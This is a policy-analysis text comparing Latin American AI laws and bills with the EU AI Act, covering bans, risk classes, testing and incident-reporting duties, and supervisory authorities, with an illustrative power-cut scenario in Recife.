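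Brazil's bill would require algorithmic impact assessments from more organisations than the AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment covers. The developer or deployer of any high-risk system would have to carry one out before putting the system on the market, and the conclusions would be public except for trade secrets. The bill also goes further than the AI Act on copyright, because developers would have to pay for the protected works they use.

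The penalties in Brazil's Senate text are much lower than those in the EU's AI Act. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, whichever is higher. The Senate text caps fines at 50 million reais per violation or 2% of a private group's revenue in Brazil, whichever is lower. Brazil's data protection law has the same limits, so the senators followed a national model for the fines, although they took the bans from a European one. The authorities could also suspend a system, which may worry a large company more than a fine. The Senate text dropped the strict liability rule proposed in 2023 and left compensation mostly to existing civil and consumer law.

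### The Chamber's postponement

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which created a special committee for it. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Luísa Canziani as committee chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and schedules a first phase of hearings until September. The committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

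In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had still not finished his report, the voting agenda was blocked and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). If the Chamber changed the bill, it would return to the Senate, so an agreement in advance could save months. In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). Without the new law, companies had to follow strict AI rules from Brazil's electoral court during the campaign.

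On 1 October, Bill 2338 was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There is no sign of a vote since. A newly elected Chamber takes office in February 2027. The Chamber normally archives unfinished bills at that point, but its rules exempt those from the Senate, so Bill 2338 should survive, though the new deputies may want a different text.

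Smaller bills are also moving forward. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on the rights of consumers who deal with AI, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination. If the general bill stalls again, Brazil could adopt some of its rights through smaller bills like this one.

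### Chile's bill under a new government

President Gabriel Boric's government introduced Chile's general AI bill in May 2024, and Congress merged it with a deputies' bill from 2023. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle on 4 August 2025, which left the individual articles for later votes.

Chile's text follows the AI Act more closely than Brazil's does. It sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The bans in the 2024 version closely match the European ones, including those on social scoring and the indiscriminate collection of facial images. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes a requirement for risk management as a "continuous and iterative process" across a system's lifecycle, which is almost the phrase in Article 9 of the AI Act. Companies must also tell people when they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious, an exception also found in the Act.

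Chile's bill adapts the AI Act mainly in how it identifies high-risk systems. The Act lists sensitive uses in an annex, but the bill would have a technical council identify the high-risk systems and advise the science ministry. This makes the list easier to update, but a company cannot tell from the bill whether its product would be high-risk. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues put the bill's highest fine at 20,000 monthly tax units, the same as the ordinary maximum in Chile's new data protection law.

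Chilean critics doubted that the country could apply such a law. The Transparency Council, a public body, warned in 2024 that "excessive or premature regulation" could harm innovation, according to Deslandes's article *Artificial intelligence* (International Bar Association, 2026). Academics also argued that the European standards were too far from local conditions and that the state lacked the necessary resources. José Luis Ambrosy, a Chilean lawyer whom Deslandes interviewed, however, thought the bill now balanced innovation and protection because it included measures for small companies and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test systems under supervision.

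President José Antonio Kast took office in March 2026. The change of government did not cancel the bill, which was still before Congress in June. But a Chilean president can speed up a bill by declaring it urgent, so Kast could slow this one by not doing so. His intentions are unclear. Another lawyer told Deslandes that a "more precautionary project" did not seem to be among the new government's immediate priorities, but she was apparently talking about a separate bill on deepfakes. A better indication is that his government obtained a postponement of the data protection law, which depends on the same unfinished agency for enforcement as the AI bill.

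### Peru's law and its regulation

Peru passed the region's first general AI law in July 2023. Law 31814 is short and promotes the use of AI for economic and social development. It contains a principle that security measures should be proportionate to risk, but no detailed list of banned or high-risk uses.

The European elements came two years later, in a regulation the government issued in September 2025. It prohibits uses such as manipulating people's decisions, mass surveillance without a legal basis and autonomous lethal systems in civilian settings. Deslandes gives recruitment and dismissal as examples of high-risk uses, which require human oversight, record-keeping and transparency about the algorithm. The draft had also listed biometric identification, critical infrastructure and decisions about students, all of which appear in the AI Act's Annex III.

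Peru's regulation took effect in January 2026, so some high-risk duties have started to apply there before their European equivalents, although organisations have one to four years to comply, depending on their sector. The regulation is weaker on enforcement, because neither it nor the law creates a separate scale of fines for AI. Authorities have to punish violations under other laws, such as data protection and consumer law. People challenging an automated decision also have to rely mainly on data protection law.

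Peru's Congress passed a brief law in favour of AI, and officials then added bans and risk classes in a regulation. Congress therefore never voted on most of the rules that resemble the EU's AI Act. This was faster than passing a law like Brazil's, but a later government can also change the regulation without Congress's approval.

### El Salvador's law to promote AI

El Salvador passed its Law for the Promotion of Artificial Intelligence and Technologies in February 2025. The law supports AI research, development and use, gives developers and researchers legal protections, and creates a national agency whose main task is to promote AI. It does not use the AI Act's system of bans and heavier duties for high-risk systems.

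Fernández de Córdova and colleagues see the law as an alternative route that favours competitiveness. They clearly prefer this route, since their report's preface criticises the region's regulators for "technopanic". But they acknowledge gaps in how El Salvador implements its policies and monitors the results. The law may attract developers, but it does little for people whom an AI system has treated unfairly. El Salvador's 2024 data protection law offers them some protection when the system uses personal data.

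### Colombia, Mexico and Argentina

None of these three countries has a general AI law. Each has several competing bills, and the Future of Privacy Forum chose one or more from each country to analyse, based on factors such as political support and similarity to advanced proposals elsewhere.

The Colombian government's 2025 bill resembles the AI Act in having four levels of risk and banning the highest. High-risk systems include those that make automated decisions without human oversight in health, justice, public security, or financial and social services. Companies would have to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights and enter them in a national register. People could opt out of limited-risk systems or switch the AI off, which the AI Act does not generally require. A Colombian bill lapses if it does not pass a first debate within the legislative year, which ended in June 2026,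 so this one may have lapsed.

Mexico's bill uses the European vocabulary with very different effects. It defines "unacceptable" risk but does not expressly ban it. It also appears to reserve high-risk systems for public security bodies and the armed forces, whereas the AI Act treats police use as a reason for closer control. The bill has a chapter on digital rights, including a right to communicate through AI, but no procedures for exercising them.

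The Argentine bill would require every public or private organisation that develops or uses AI to register its systems, regardless of risk. The EU's register mostly covers high-risk systems, so a shop with a simple chatbot would face more paperwork in Argentina than in the EU. Smart found that many Argentine bills copy the structure and language of the AI Act or of UNESCO's ethics recommendation without adapting them to the country's institutions. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues found that none of almost fifty bills had made significant progress.

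### The texts compared

The ratings below measure each text against the AI Act. For Mexico and Argentina, they cover only the bills described above.

| Text | Status | Scope | Banned uses | Risk classes | Individual rights | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Senate text of 2024 | Before the Chamber | Copied | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted, stronger | Adapted, weaker |
| Chile, general AI bill | Before Congress in June 2026 | Copied | Copied | Adapted, list left to the government | Adapted, mainly notice | Adapted, weaker |
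| Peru, 2023 law and 2025 regulation | In force, with duties phased in | Copied | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted, mainly notice | Dropped |
| El Salvador, 2025 law | In force | Adapted, for promotion | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Colombia, government bill of 2025 | Not passed, may have lapsed | Copied | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted, with an opt-out | Adapted, through an existing regulator |
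| Mexico, one bill | Not passed | Copied | Dropped | Adapted | Adapted, without procedures | Not rated |
| Argentina, one bill | Not passed | Copied | Adapted | Adapted, with a register for all systems | Not rated | Not rated |

Legislators copied the broad scope most often. They nearly always changed the risk classes, usually by giving regulators more freedom to decide what counts as high-risk. None of the rated texts matches the European fines.

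### Are these laws transplants?

Lawyers and scholars disagree about how far these texts are legal transplants. Deslandes reports that AI governance in the region has so far followed the EU model. Ambrosy calls the regional agenda a "horizontal, risk-based framework inspired by Europe", and another lawyer in the article notes that the region's data protection and cybersecurity rules are also closer to Europe's than to US rules.

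The risk classes and lists of bans support this view, and Chile's near-identical wording is the best evidence of direct borrowing. Brazil's and Chile's definitions of AI also resemble the EU's, but this is weaker evidence. Mendes and Kira note that both the Brazilian bill and the AI Act reflect an OECD definition, so the two texts could agree without either having copied the other.

Practitioners at the 2025 privacy conference covered by IAPP thought EU-style regulation was unlikely to take root in Latin America. Peruzzotti suggested that countries might do better to find where AI fits into their existing laws and amend those. The record so far mostly supports this view. Several of the laws passed are narrow, such as the Brazilian penalty for violence against women and a 2025 Peruvian law that increases sentences for crimes committed with AI. However, months after the conference, Peru issued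 its regulation, which bans some uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk, so European ideas can enter national rules without a legislature passing a copy of the AI Act.

These two views are compatible because a bill can closely follow European law and still never pass. Deslandes describes what drafters write, while the panel was predicting what countries would adopt and be able to run.

Mendes and Kira disagree more directly with the idea of a transplant. They argue that Brazil's bill does more than reflect the Brussels effect, because it guarantees individual rights, gives people ways to enforce them and includes rules on civil liability. Mendes helped lead the commission of jurists, so she was defending a text she had worked on. They wrote a year before the Senate vote, and most of the special liability rules have since been removed. Most of the rights remain, and the jurists had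 included a right to an explanation before the EU added one to the AI Act.

But the GDPR already gave people the right to contest automated decisions and obtain human review. Here the bill departs from the AI Act by following an older European model that Brazil had already adopted. The payment for copyright holders and the ban on autonomous weapons are stronger evidence of independent drafting, because neither is in the GDPR or the AI Act.

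Smart is more critical and regards much of the borrowing, especially in Argentina, as "regulatory mimicry" that may deepen the region's dependence on foreign models. His study examined bills as first introduced, so it could not show how legislators later adapted them. In Brazil the later changes were considerable, and many came from domestic industry groups, artists and political parties. El Salvador is the clearest exception to the pattern of Latin America following Europe, because its law has almost none of the AI Act's main features.

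## Audits, red-teaming and incident reporting in the Latin American texts

Latin American drafters borrowed bans and risk classes more readily than duties on companies to find out whether their systems are dangerous. None of the region's general AI laws and bills is known to require red-teaming. Brazil's bill, the most detailed, requires tests and incident reports but leaves regulators to decide what the tests must show, how soon a company must report and whether anyone outside the company checks.

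The fullest version of the Brazilian clauses is in the report that Gomes presented in early December 2024, shortly before the committee vote. The committee then made further cuts, and the Senate attached a revised text on 19 December, nine days after senators approved the bill, so article numbers in the final text may differ slightly. The Chamber of Deputies does not appear to have published its own version.

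### What each text requires

In the table, "not established" means that published summaries leave the point open. The text may still contain such a duty.

| Duty | Brazil, Senate text | Chile, general AI bill | Peru, law and regulation | El Salvador, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before use | Required for high-risk systems | Not established | Not established | Not established |
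| Testing for reliability and security | Required for high-risk systems, to "appropriate" levels | Risk management must detect failures and malfunctions | General principle of security in proportion to risk | Not established |
| Adversarial testing | Not required | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Outside audit | Only if the authority orders one | Not established | Not established | Not established |
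| General-purpose models | Initial assessment for all, more duties for systemic risk, no compute threshold | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Serious-incident reports | To the sector regulator, by a deadline still to be set | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Access for regulators or researchers | The authority can audit; accredited institutions can obtain data | Not established | Not established | Not established |

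Chile's bill would require companies to review their risk management periodically and look for deviations from a system's intended purpose, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Such self-monitoring is useful but different from an audit. Peru's draft regulation set governance duties for developers, deployers and distributors of all AI systems, regardless of risk. El Salvador's law has no high-risk class to which such duties could apply.

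Colombia's government bill would let the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce conduct audits and take preventive measures, particularly where a system uses personal data. The Argentine bill would require AI systems to be assessed for bias, discrimination and transparency before sale, and developers would have to describe their security safeguards in a national register.

### Brazil's rules on testing and audits

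Article 18 of the Brazilian text requires the developer of a high-risk system to run tests "para avaliação de níveis apropriados de segurança" (to assess appropriate levels of safety or security, as "segurança" can mean either). The deployer must document tests of reliability and safety, and use tools that help it check accuracy and find unlawful discrimination. Both need only make "reasonable efforts" in line with the state of the art, and sector regulators, such as those for electricity or health, may relax or waive the duties. The article does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, so a developer could comply by checking how the system handles ordinary requests, without anyone trying to make it fail.

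Under Brazil's AI bill, the data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate the regulators. Article 49 lets it "realizar ou determinar auditorias" (carry out or order audits) when it needs to check compliance, but only for high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects. Under Article 34, regulators may accredit Brazilian or foreign organisations to assess whether companies follow the rules. The ANPD must publish a list of accredited organisations, but companies do not have to hire one before releasing a product. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a power to have an external auditor verify impact assessments in some regulated sectors, but Gomes's last report on the bill contains no such clause.

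The ANPD could also accredit institutions to obtain data for audits and research, subject to confidentiality and trade secret protections. CADE, Brazil's competition authority, would have the most explicit power over training data. It could order developers of high-risk systems to hand over their training, validation and test data, but only to investigate concrete signs of an antitrust violation.

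### General-purpose models without a compute threshold

Developers of general-purpose and generative systems must make a preliminary assessment of the risks, including any systemic risk. If they find systemic risk, Article 30 requires them to document their tests and any risks they could not reduce, publish a summary of the training data, and write clear instructions before commercial release. These rules also cover open-source models. A developer may join a code of good practice to show that it complies.

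The bill's test for systemic risk is an "impacto significativo" (significant impact) on fundamental rights, which leaves more to the developer's judgment than the AI Act's compute threshold does. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but it has to judge its model's effects on people's rights, and it has a commercial interest in judging them small. The ANPD can order a system's reclassification, but would first need evidence that the developer was wrong.

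The definition also fits some dangers better than others. A model that ranks Black job applicants lower clearly affects fundamental rights. A model's help with a cyberattack on a power station would count only because the attack might harm people.

### When a company must report an incident

Article 42 requires companies to report serious security incidents to the sector regulator within a period to be established ("em prazo a ser estabelecido"). Reportable events include interruptions to critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The clause is broader than the AI Act's in one respect, because it also covers risks to life, while the AI Act requires actual harm.

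In Brazil, companies don't have to report an incident until the sector regulator has set the deadline and defined how serious an incident must be to require a report. The country could end up with different deadlines for banks, hospitals and power companies, and no deadline in sectors where the regulator never sets one.

Under a separate clause in Article 25, a company that discovers an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights after release must inform the sector regulator and the other companies in the supply chain "imediatamente" (immediately), though the clause sets no specific deadline. The clause is in the section on impact assessments for high-risk systems, so developers of other systems could argue that it does not apply to them.

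A July 2025 proposal to the Chamber's committee, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, would add a definition of "evento adverso" (adverse event) covering failures or unexpected behaviour that reveal a risk, even if no harm follows immediately. Combined with a duty to report, this would let regulators learn from near misses.

### How the Senate weakened the safety duties

The most useful comparison is between the version that Gomes presented in July 2024 and his last report five months later.

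| Duty | July 2024 | Early December 2024 | Who asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment | Mandatory | Good practice, except for general-purpose and generative AI | Gomes cited an amendment by Mara Gabrilli |
| Public participation in impact assessments | Required, with exceptions | Only where regulators require it | Several senators, including Marcos Pontes and Laércio Oliveira |
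| Suitable, representative training data for high-risk systems | Required | Removed | Not stated |
| Tests of general-purpose models | All developers must show that they identified and reduced risks | Developers of systemic-risk models must document their tests | Not stated |
| Predictable and correctable general-purpose systems | Required | Removed | Not stated |
| Technical documents for the authority | Available for five years | No such period | Not stated |
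| Outside audits | The authority may order an "external and independent" audit | The authority may carry out or order audits | Not stated |
| Incident reports | Within a "reasonable" time | Within a period to be established | Gabrilli sought a single report under the sector regulator's rules |
| Risk reduction for generative AI | Required before release | Kept by Gomes, then cut by the committee | Marcos Rogério |

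Senator Mecias de Jesus had asked to delete the preliminary assessment. In his November report, Gomes refused because the assessment was important for classifying risk, but the same report made it voluntary. He attributed this change to Gabrilli's amendment, although by his own summary she had asked only for a faster procedure for accepting analyses by foreign authorities. Sector regulators kept the power to demand an assessment from a particular company.

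Gomes also changed his position on public participation. In July he rejected amendments from Pontes, Oliveira and others, arguing that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny. By December he had partly accepted several of those amendments to remove what he now called excessive requirements.

Under the new wording on general-purpose models, a developer can comply by documenting its tests, even if the results are poor. The July text required it to show that it had reduced the risks. That text also required general-purpose systems to have an appropriate level of "corrigibilidade", or corrigibility, which in AI safety research means that people can correct or stop a system without it resisting. The bill did not define the term, so companies might have read it more loosely, but removing it left nothing similar among the duties for these models.

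Other changes narrowed the law's reach. After amendments by Rogério and Oliveira, Gomes added the exemption for testing before release, which excludes testing in real-world conditions. He also removed the role of a designated person in charge of AI within each company, to avoid making corporate structures too rigid. The general principles became vaguer too. The 2023 bill, published by the Senado Federal, called for precautions against systemic risks from intentional and unintentional uses, while the later version refers only to "risks and harms".

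Gomes described the November text as "much less ex-ante", meaning it relied less on checks before release, and contrasted it with Europe's precautionary approach. So the weakening was at least partly deliberate.

Rogério objected to the generative AI clause on free speech grounds. His amendment would have deleted the article, which covered risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, fundamental rights and the environment. According to Brasil de Fato, he said when the committee reached its deal that he had feared the disputed passages would harm freedom of expression.

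The role of companies is harder to trace. Brasil de Fato attributed an earlier failure to hold the committee vote to right-wing resistance and to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry. In another article, it named Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. These reports are evidence that companies opposed the bill in general, but they do not show who obtained the changes to the audit or testing clauses.

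### Bias audits in the consumer bill

The consumer-rights bill before the Chamber is narrower. Deputy David Soares combined three bills into a text that would prohibit AI systems that discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and provide for audits against such discrimination, according to TeleSíntese.

A bias audit is easier to specify than a general safety test, but it still needs a standard. If an auditor finds that a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants with similar incomes and debts, someone must decide how large a gap is unlawful and which differences between applicants can justify it. Bias audits also would not show whether a model could help with a cyberattack or ignore its operator's instructions.

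### Three ways a safety clause can fail

Brazil's senators left out a duty to red-team. A regulator might fill part of this gap with guidance, because Article 18 refers to the state of the art and red-teaming is now a normal way to test advanced models. But a company could challenge that guidance more easily than a duty written into the law.

A legislature can also require testing without setting a standard or ensuring that qualified testers exist. One hospital might try a diagnostic system on 200 patient records, and another on 20,000 records that include rare diseases and poor scans. Both could claim to have tested for "appropriate" safety. Accredited assessors could judge the difference, but the bill permits regulators to accredit them without requiring it. Such details can take years to settle. The ANPD, for example, set the deadline for reporting data breaches only in 2024.

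Developers abroad may ignore a duty even when it applies to them. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and most general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Gomes's text has no such requirement, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum lists authorised representatives and importers among the operators in Chile's bill. Brazil would have to rely on a developer's wish to keep doing business there, as it did with Meta in 2024. A developer that offers a model for free download and earns nothing in Brazil would have much less reason to comply. The ANPD would probably have to act against the Brazilian companies using the model instead.

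### A worked example: a power cut in Recife

Suppose an electricity distributor in Recife uses a maintenance agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. A São Paulo software company built the agent on a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which an American developer supplies over the internet. One night the agent switches off the wrong substations. About 200,000 homes lose power, and a patient who depends on a ventilator dies.

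Suppose also that Brazil has enacted the bill largely as Gomes last presented it, and that at least two years have passed since it was published. The rules for general-purpose models would have taken effect 180 days after publication, but most of the law, including the incident clause and all the penalties, would have taken effect after two years. For about 18 months, regulators could not have punished a developer for breaking the rules for general-purpose models.

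The distributor is a deployer, and the other two companies are developers. All three are "AI agents" under the bill, and Article 42 does not specify which of them must report. The report would probably go to Aneel, the electricity regulator. If Aneel has set a deadline and defined a serious incident, the distributor would be the obvious company to file the report, because it would learn of the power cut first. If Aneel has done neither, Article 42 requires no report from anyone. The distributor would still have to follow any existing rules on power cuts, but these may not require it to mention the AI model.

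Regulators would next need to know whether the system was high-risk. The bill's list includes safety devices in electricity networks, but a maintenance agent may not be a safety device. In July 2024 Gomes also limited this category to unlawful or abusive uses, after partly accepting amendments from Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho and Vanderlan Cardoso. The companies could argue that an accident falls outside it. If they succeeded, the impact assessment and the testing duties in Article 18 would not apply. The ANPD might also be unable to audit the system, because a power cut is a physical effect and not obviously a legal one.

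Evidence about the model itself would be even harder to obtain. If the American developer had decided that its model posed no systemic risk, Article 30 would not have required it to document its tests. Even if it had documented them, the ANPD could no longer rely on the July requirement to keep technical documents available for five years. The developer would have to cooperate with the São Paulo company to reduce the risk, but that duty does not require it to give the ANPD access to the model.

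Aneel could order the companies to limit the damage after confirming that the incident was serious. The ANPD could impose daily fines or other preventive measures if it feared irreparable harm, much as it did in the Meta case. The simplest measure would be to stop the distributor from using the agent. Making the American developer change its model would be much harder, especially if it had no Brazilian subsidiary.

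The patient's family would have a better chance in court. Under Article 37, a judge must shift the burden of proof to the defendant if the victim is in a weak position or the way the system works makes proof too difficult. The companies would then have to show that they were not responsible, which might reveal technical evidence that the regulators could not obtain. But a lawsuit could take years, and other power companies might be using the same agent in the meantime.

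### The case for putting nearer harms first

A defender of the Brazilian bill could reply that it is right to prioritize discrimination, work and the public sector. No developer of the most capable models is based in Latin America, so a local regulator cannot easily inspect those models before release. A small authority that assigned its few specialists to repeat American laboratories' tests would have fewer people to check the AI that local banks, employers and police already use.

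Article 23 of Brazil's AI bill requires public bodies to record who used a high-risk system, in which case and why. They must stop using the system if the impact assessment finds risks that they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce. This is one of the bill's strongest safety duties. It also applies to companies that run public services, but not to other private companies.

The bill is less consistent with these priorities elsewhere. Gomes rejected two amendments that would have guaranteed human review when an employer uses AI to discipline or dismiss workers. The general right to human review of high-risk decisions covers some of these cases, but the section on work only requires the authorities to write guidelines. Removing the requirement for representative training data also weakened protection against discrimination, the harm that the defence puts first.

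The location of developers is a good reason not to make every Latin American country red-team frontier models itself, but it doesn't justify leaving incident reports without a deadline. The incident in Recife would happen in Brazil wherever the developer was based. Brazil could have handled foreign models with less work through an approach suggested by Gabrilli's original request, keeping the preliminary assessment mandatory and letting companies meet part of it with analyses that foreign authorities had already accepted.

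## Who would supervise AI in Latin America

Even if a Latin American country accepted foreign analyses, one of its own authorities would have to decide which to trust and what to do when they revealed a problem. A government can give this job to its data protection authority, to a new AI agency, or to the regulators of banking, health and other sectors, with one body to coordinate them.

The AI Act gives EU countries a similar choice, and Saverino and colleagues describe how differently these countries have approached it. Spain created a new agency, and all but one of the members of its governing council have links to a ministry. Italy's data protection authority asked for the role, but the government preferred its agencies for digital administration and cybersecurity. In France, the Council of State, which advises the government, recommended expanding the data protection authority. The Act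 requires supervisors to act independently and impartially, but a Latin American government that kept AI supervision close to its ministries could still cite European precedents, which it could not do for data protection.

### Brazil's national system

Brazil's bill combines several of these options. The text Gomes presented in December 2024 would create a National System for the Regulation and Governance of AI (SIA), coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD). Sector regulators, such as the Central Bank, would supervise AI in their own fields, and a cooperation council and a committee of scientists would advise. Senator Laércio Oliveira wanted to add three representatives of business confederations. Gomes refused because the system's purpose is to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interests.

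The ANPD would write the general rules, for example on how to carry out an impact assessment, and sector regulators would write the specific ones. In sectors without a regulator, the ANPD would have full powers to make rules, inspect and punish.

This "residual" role could become the ANPD's largest task. The Central Bank could supervise a lender's scoring model, and the health regulator Anvisa could supervise a diagnostic system. But neither a supermarket chain's hiring software nor a general-purpose model has an obvious sector regulator, so the ANPD would probably have to supervise both. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to delete this residual power because they thought it concentrated too much authority in the ANPD. Gomes kept it, arguing that it filled a gap.

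Besides ordering audits, the ANPD could at any time demand details of the AI systems that public bodies develop or use. It could also take anonymous complaints and investigate high-risk systems jointly with sector regulators. It could impose fines, suspend a system's development, supply or operation, even permanently, and prohibit a company from using particular databases. A company that supplied a banned system would face at least a fine and a suspension of its activities. Public bodies would be exempt from fines but not from the bill's other penalties.

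Before it could impose penalties, the ANPD would have to publish its method for setting them, after a public consultation and a study of the method's likely effects. The same requirement delayed its first data protection fine until 2023.

### The dispute over the coordinator

In its proposals on the bill, the ANPD (2024) described itself as the most suitable body to lead the system. According to Saverino and colleagues, it had criticised the idea of a separate AI regulator because the two bodies' powers would overlap. The ANPD has an obvious interest in gaining powers, but its concern about overlap is reasonable because AI systems for hiring, lending and identification all use personal data. Critics told the Chamber's committee that most AI applications do not use personal data. They wanted the system's members to elect one of themselves as coordinator every two years. Rotation would prevent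 the ANPD from dominating, but each new coordinator would have to learn the job.

Data Privacy Brasil, which had contributed to the jurists' draft, commissioned a legal opinion on the system. The opinion, *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (Palma, 2025), supports the basic design. Palma argues that no single "super agency" could have the knowledge or the money to regulate uses as different as monitoring dams, analysing medical tests and controlling road traffic. She adds that a single agency would run a considerable risk of capture, meaning it would come to serve the companies it regulates. The first argument is stronger, because a sector regulator that deals with the same few banks or power companies every week is also open to capture.

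The ANPD would coordinate the other regulators without authority over them. Palma considers its general rules binding on the whole system, but the ANPD and another regulator could still disagree about whether a particular rule contradicted them. For example, the ANPD might require lenders to explain each refusal in detail, and the Central Bank might then allow them to give a short standard reason. Palma therefore proposes a shared rulemaking agenda, joint decisions and a procedure for settling conflicts.

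Saverino and colleagues are more pessimistic. They warn of conflicting decisions, overlapping powers and legal uncertainty, based on how the GDPR has been enforced. They also suggest that the ANPD may need a constitutional amendment before it can supervise AI, because Brazil passed one in 2022 to confirm federal power over data protection. The need for an amendment seems a smaller risk, since the ANPD had already been working for more than a year when the 2022 amendment passed.

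Palma also doubts that fines will do much. She writes that Brazilian authorities detect few violations and collect only a tiny share of the fines they impose. Federal regulators have therefore turned to agreements in which a company corrects its conduct or makes investments instead of paying a fine. The AI bill allows agreements to end irregularities, and the ANPD's compliance plan with Meta shows that such agreements can change a large company's behaviour. But a regulator with little technical knowledge could easily accept promises that are weaker than they sound.

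### Chile, Peru and El Salvador

Chile's first AI bill, from 2023, would have created a national commission to authorise every AI system, from spam filters to medical devices, before anyone developed, sold or used it. The government's 2024 bill replaced the commission with an advisory technical council and gave enforcement to the new Personal Data Protection Agency, on the grounds that every AI system relies on data.

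AI's use of data is a weak reason for choosing a data protection agency to supervise it, because the data need not be personal. A robot arm can injure a factory worker without processing anyone's personal data. Saverino and colleagues point out that the agency does not specialise in product safety or in assessing AI systems. It also has no governing council yet, so it would have to learn two laws at once.

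Peru's 2023 law gives the leading role to the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office. A later bill, no. 7033, would let the Secretariat inspect and audit AI systems, keep a public register, receive complaints and ban systems that break the law. Congress is not known to have passed it, and it may have lapsed when a new Congress took office in July 2026.

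El Salvador chose a new body, the National Artificial Intelligence Agency, but gave it few safety rules to enforce.

| Body | Legal basis | What it may demand or inspect | How it may punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, ANPD | Senate text, not yet law | Information from public bodies; audits of high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects | Warnings, fines, suspensions and database bans |
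| Brazil, sector regulators | Senate text, not yet law | Incident reports and AI systems in their own sectors | Within their sectors |
| Chile, Personal Data Protection Agency | Bill, not yet law | Compliance with the AI law | Fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units |
| Peru, Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation | In force | General oversight; audits only under the later bill | No AI fines of its own |
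| El Salvador, National AI Agency | In force | No high-risk duties to check | No high-risk duties to enforce |

### Does AI repeat the data protection pattern?

Saverino and colleagues predict that the region's AI laws will follow the same path as its recent data protection reforms, in which legislators adopted broad statutes inspired by Europe, and local institutions, budgets and politics then reshaped them. They borrow the term "GDPR mimesis" for legislators' habit of reusing the GDPR's concepts and institutions whenever they regulate a new technology. Because officials already know those concepts, a similar AI law is easier for them to understand. But governments in the region also want AI to bring growth, and they have little money to supervise it.

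The prediction that Latin American countries will reshape European AI rules locally is hard to refute, because almost any departure from the European text could count as reshaping. It is easier to test the narrower prediction that governments will have existing bodies supervise AI and that legal duties will take effect before anyone can enforce them.

The four main cases mostly support the first point. Brazil and Peru turned to existing bodies, and Chile to one it was already setting up for data protection, but El Salvador created a new agency. Ecuador's 2024 bill also proposes a new authority, but it was still before the National Assembly when Saverino and colleagues wrote. Only Peru offers much evidence so far on the second point. Its duties have begun to take effect, but its supervisor has no AI fines.

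Other facts fit the article's explanation less well. El Salvador, which the article does not discuss, did not start from a broad European-style statute. Peru began with a short law promoting AI and added European elements by regulation. In Brazil, senators weakened the safety duties before the bill left the Senate. Amendments and lobbying explain those changes better than a lack of money does, although the article also mentions political economy, which could include them.

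Saverino and colleagues recommend that large countries expand their data protection authorities and that medium-sized ones set up a specialised body to coordinate AI supervision. They think Peru's centralised model could work where a government has strong digital leadership. Experience with data protection casts doubt on the advice for medium-sized countries. Chile has spent years trying to open a new agency, whereas Colombia's existing regulator could start work at once. A medium-sized country would probably get results sooner by adding a small AI team to a regulator that already inspects and fines companies.

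### What it takes to check a safety test

Suppose a developer tells the ANPD that its chatbot gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to elicit them. The simplest check is to read the test report closely. An official would ask which version of the model the developer tested, how hard the testers tried, and whether customers can use tools that the testers could not. This takes a few people who know how such tests go wrong, but hardly any computing power.

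The authority could also repeat part of the test. It would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to support the developer's claim, because a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce at least one failure in that many attempts about 95% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A program can send 3,000 questions to a chatbot in a day, but testing an agent that works for several hours on each task would cost far more.

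The computing power needed also depends on access to the model. For a closed model, the authority can pay to use the developer's service. But the developer may be able to see the test questions, and its terms of use may forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. An authority needs a legal right to run such tests. Preferably, it would also have a version of the model without the outer filters, to see what happens if those filters fail.

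If the developer has published the model for download, the authority can run it privately but needs its own machines. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. That would fill ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing text requires additional memory. A national computing centre could run such a model, but a small regulator probably couldn't on its own.

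Whichever way it tests the model, the authority also needs a standard to judge the results against.

### What the region already has

Latin America has more experience in checking organisations than in checking AI models. Brazil's Inmetro, Colombia's ONAC and Chile's INN already accredit laboratories and certification bodies, so governments would not have to create an accreditation system for AI from scratch. Auditors can also use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. But this standard covers a company's procedures, so a company with careful policies could be certified and still release a model that helps with cyberattacks.

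The most relevant technical skills are probably in research centres. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) has led work on Latam-GPT, a language model for the region. The University of São Paulo has a large AI centre, set up with funding from IBM and a state research foundation. People who can train or adapt a model could learn to evaluate one fairly quickly. A regulator that used these researchers would still have to check for conflicts of interest, especially if a company had funded their centre.

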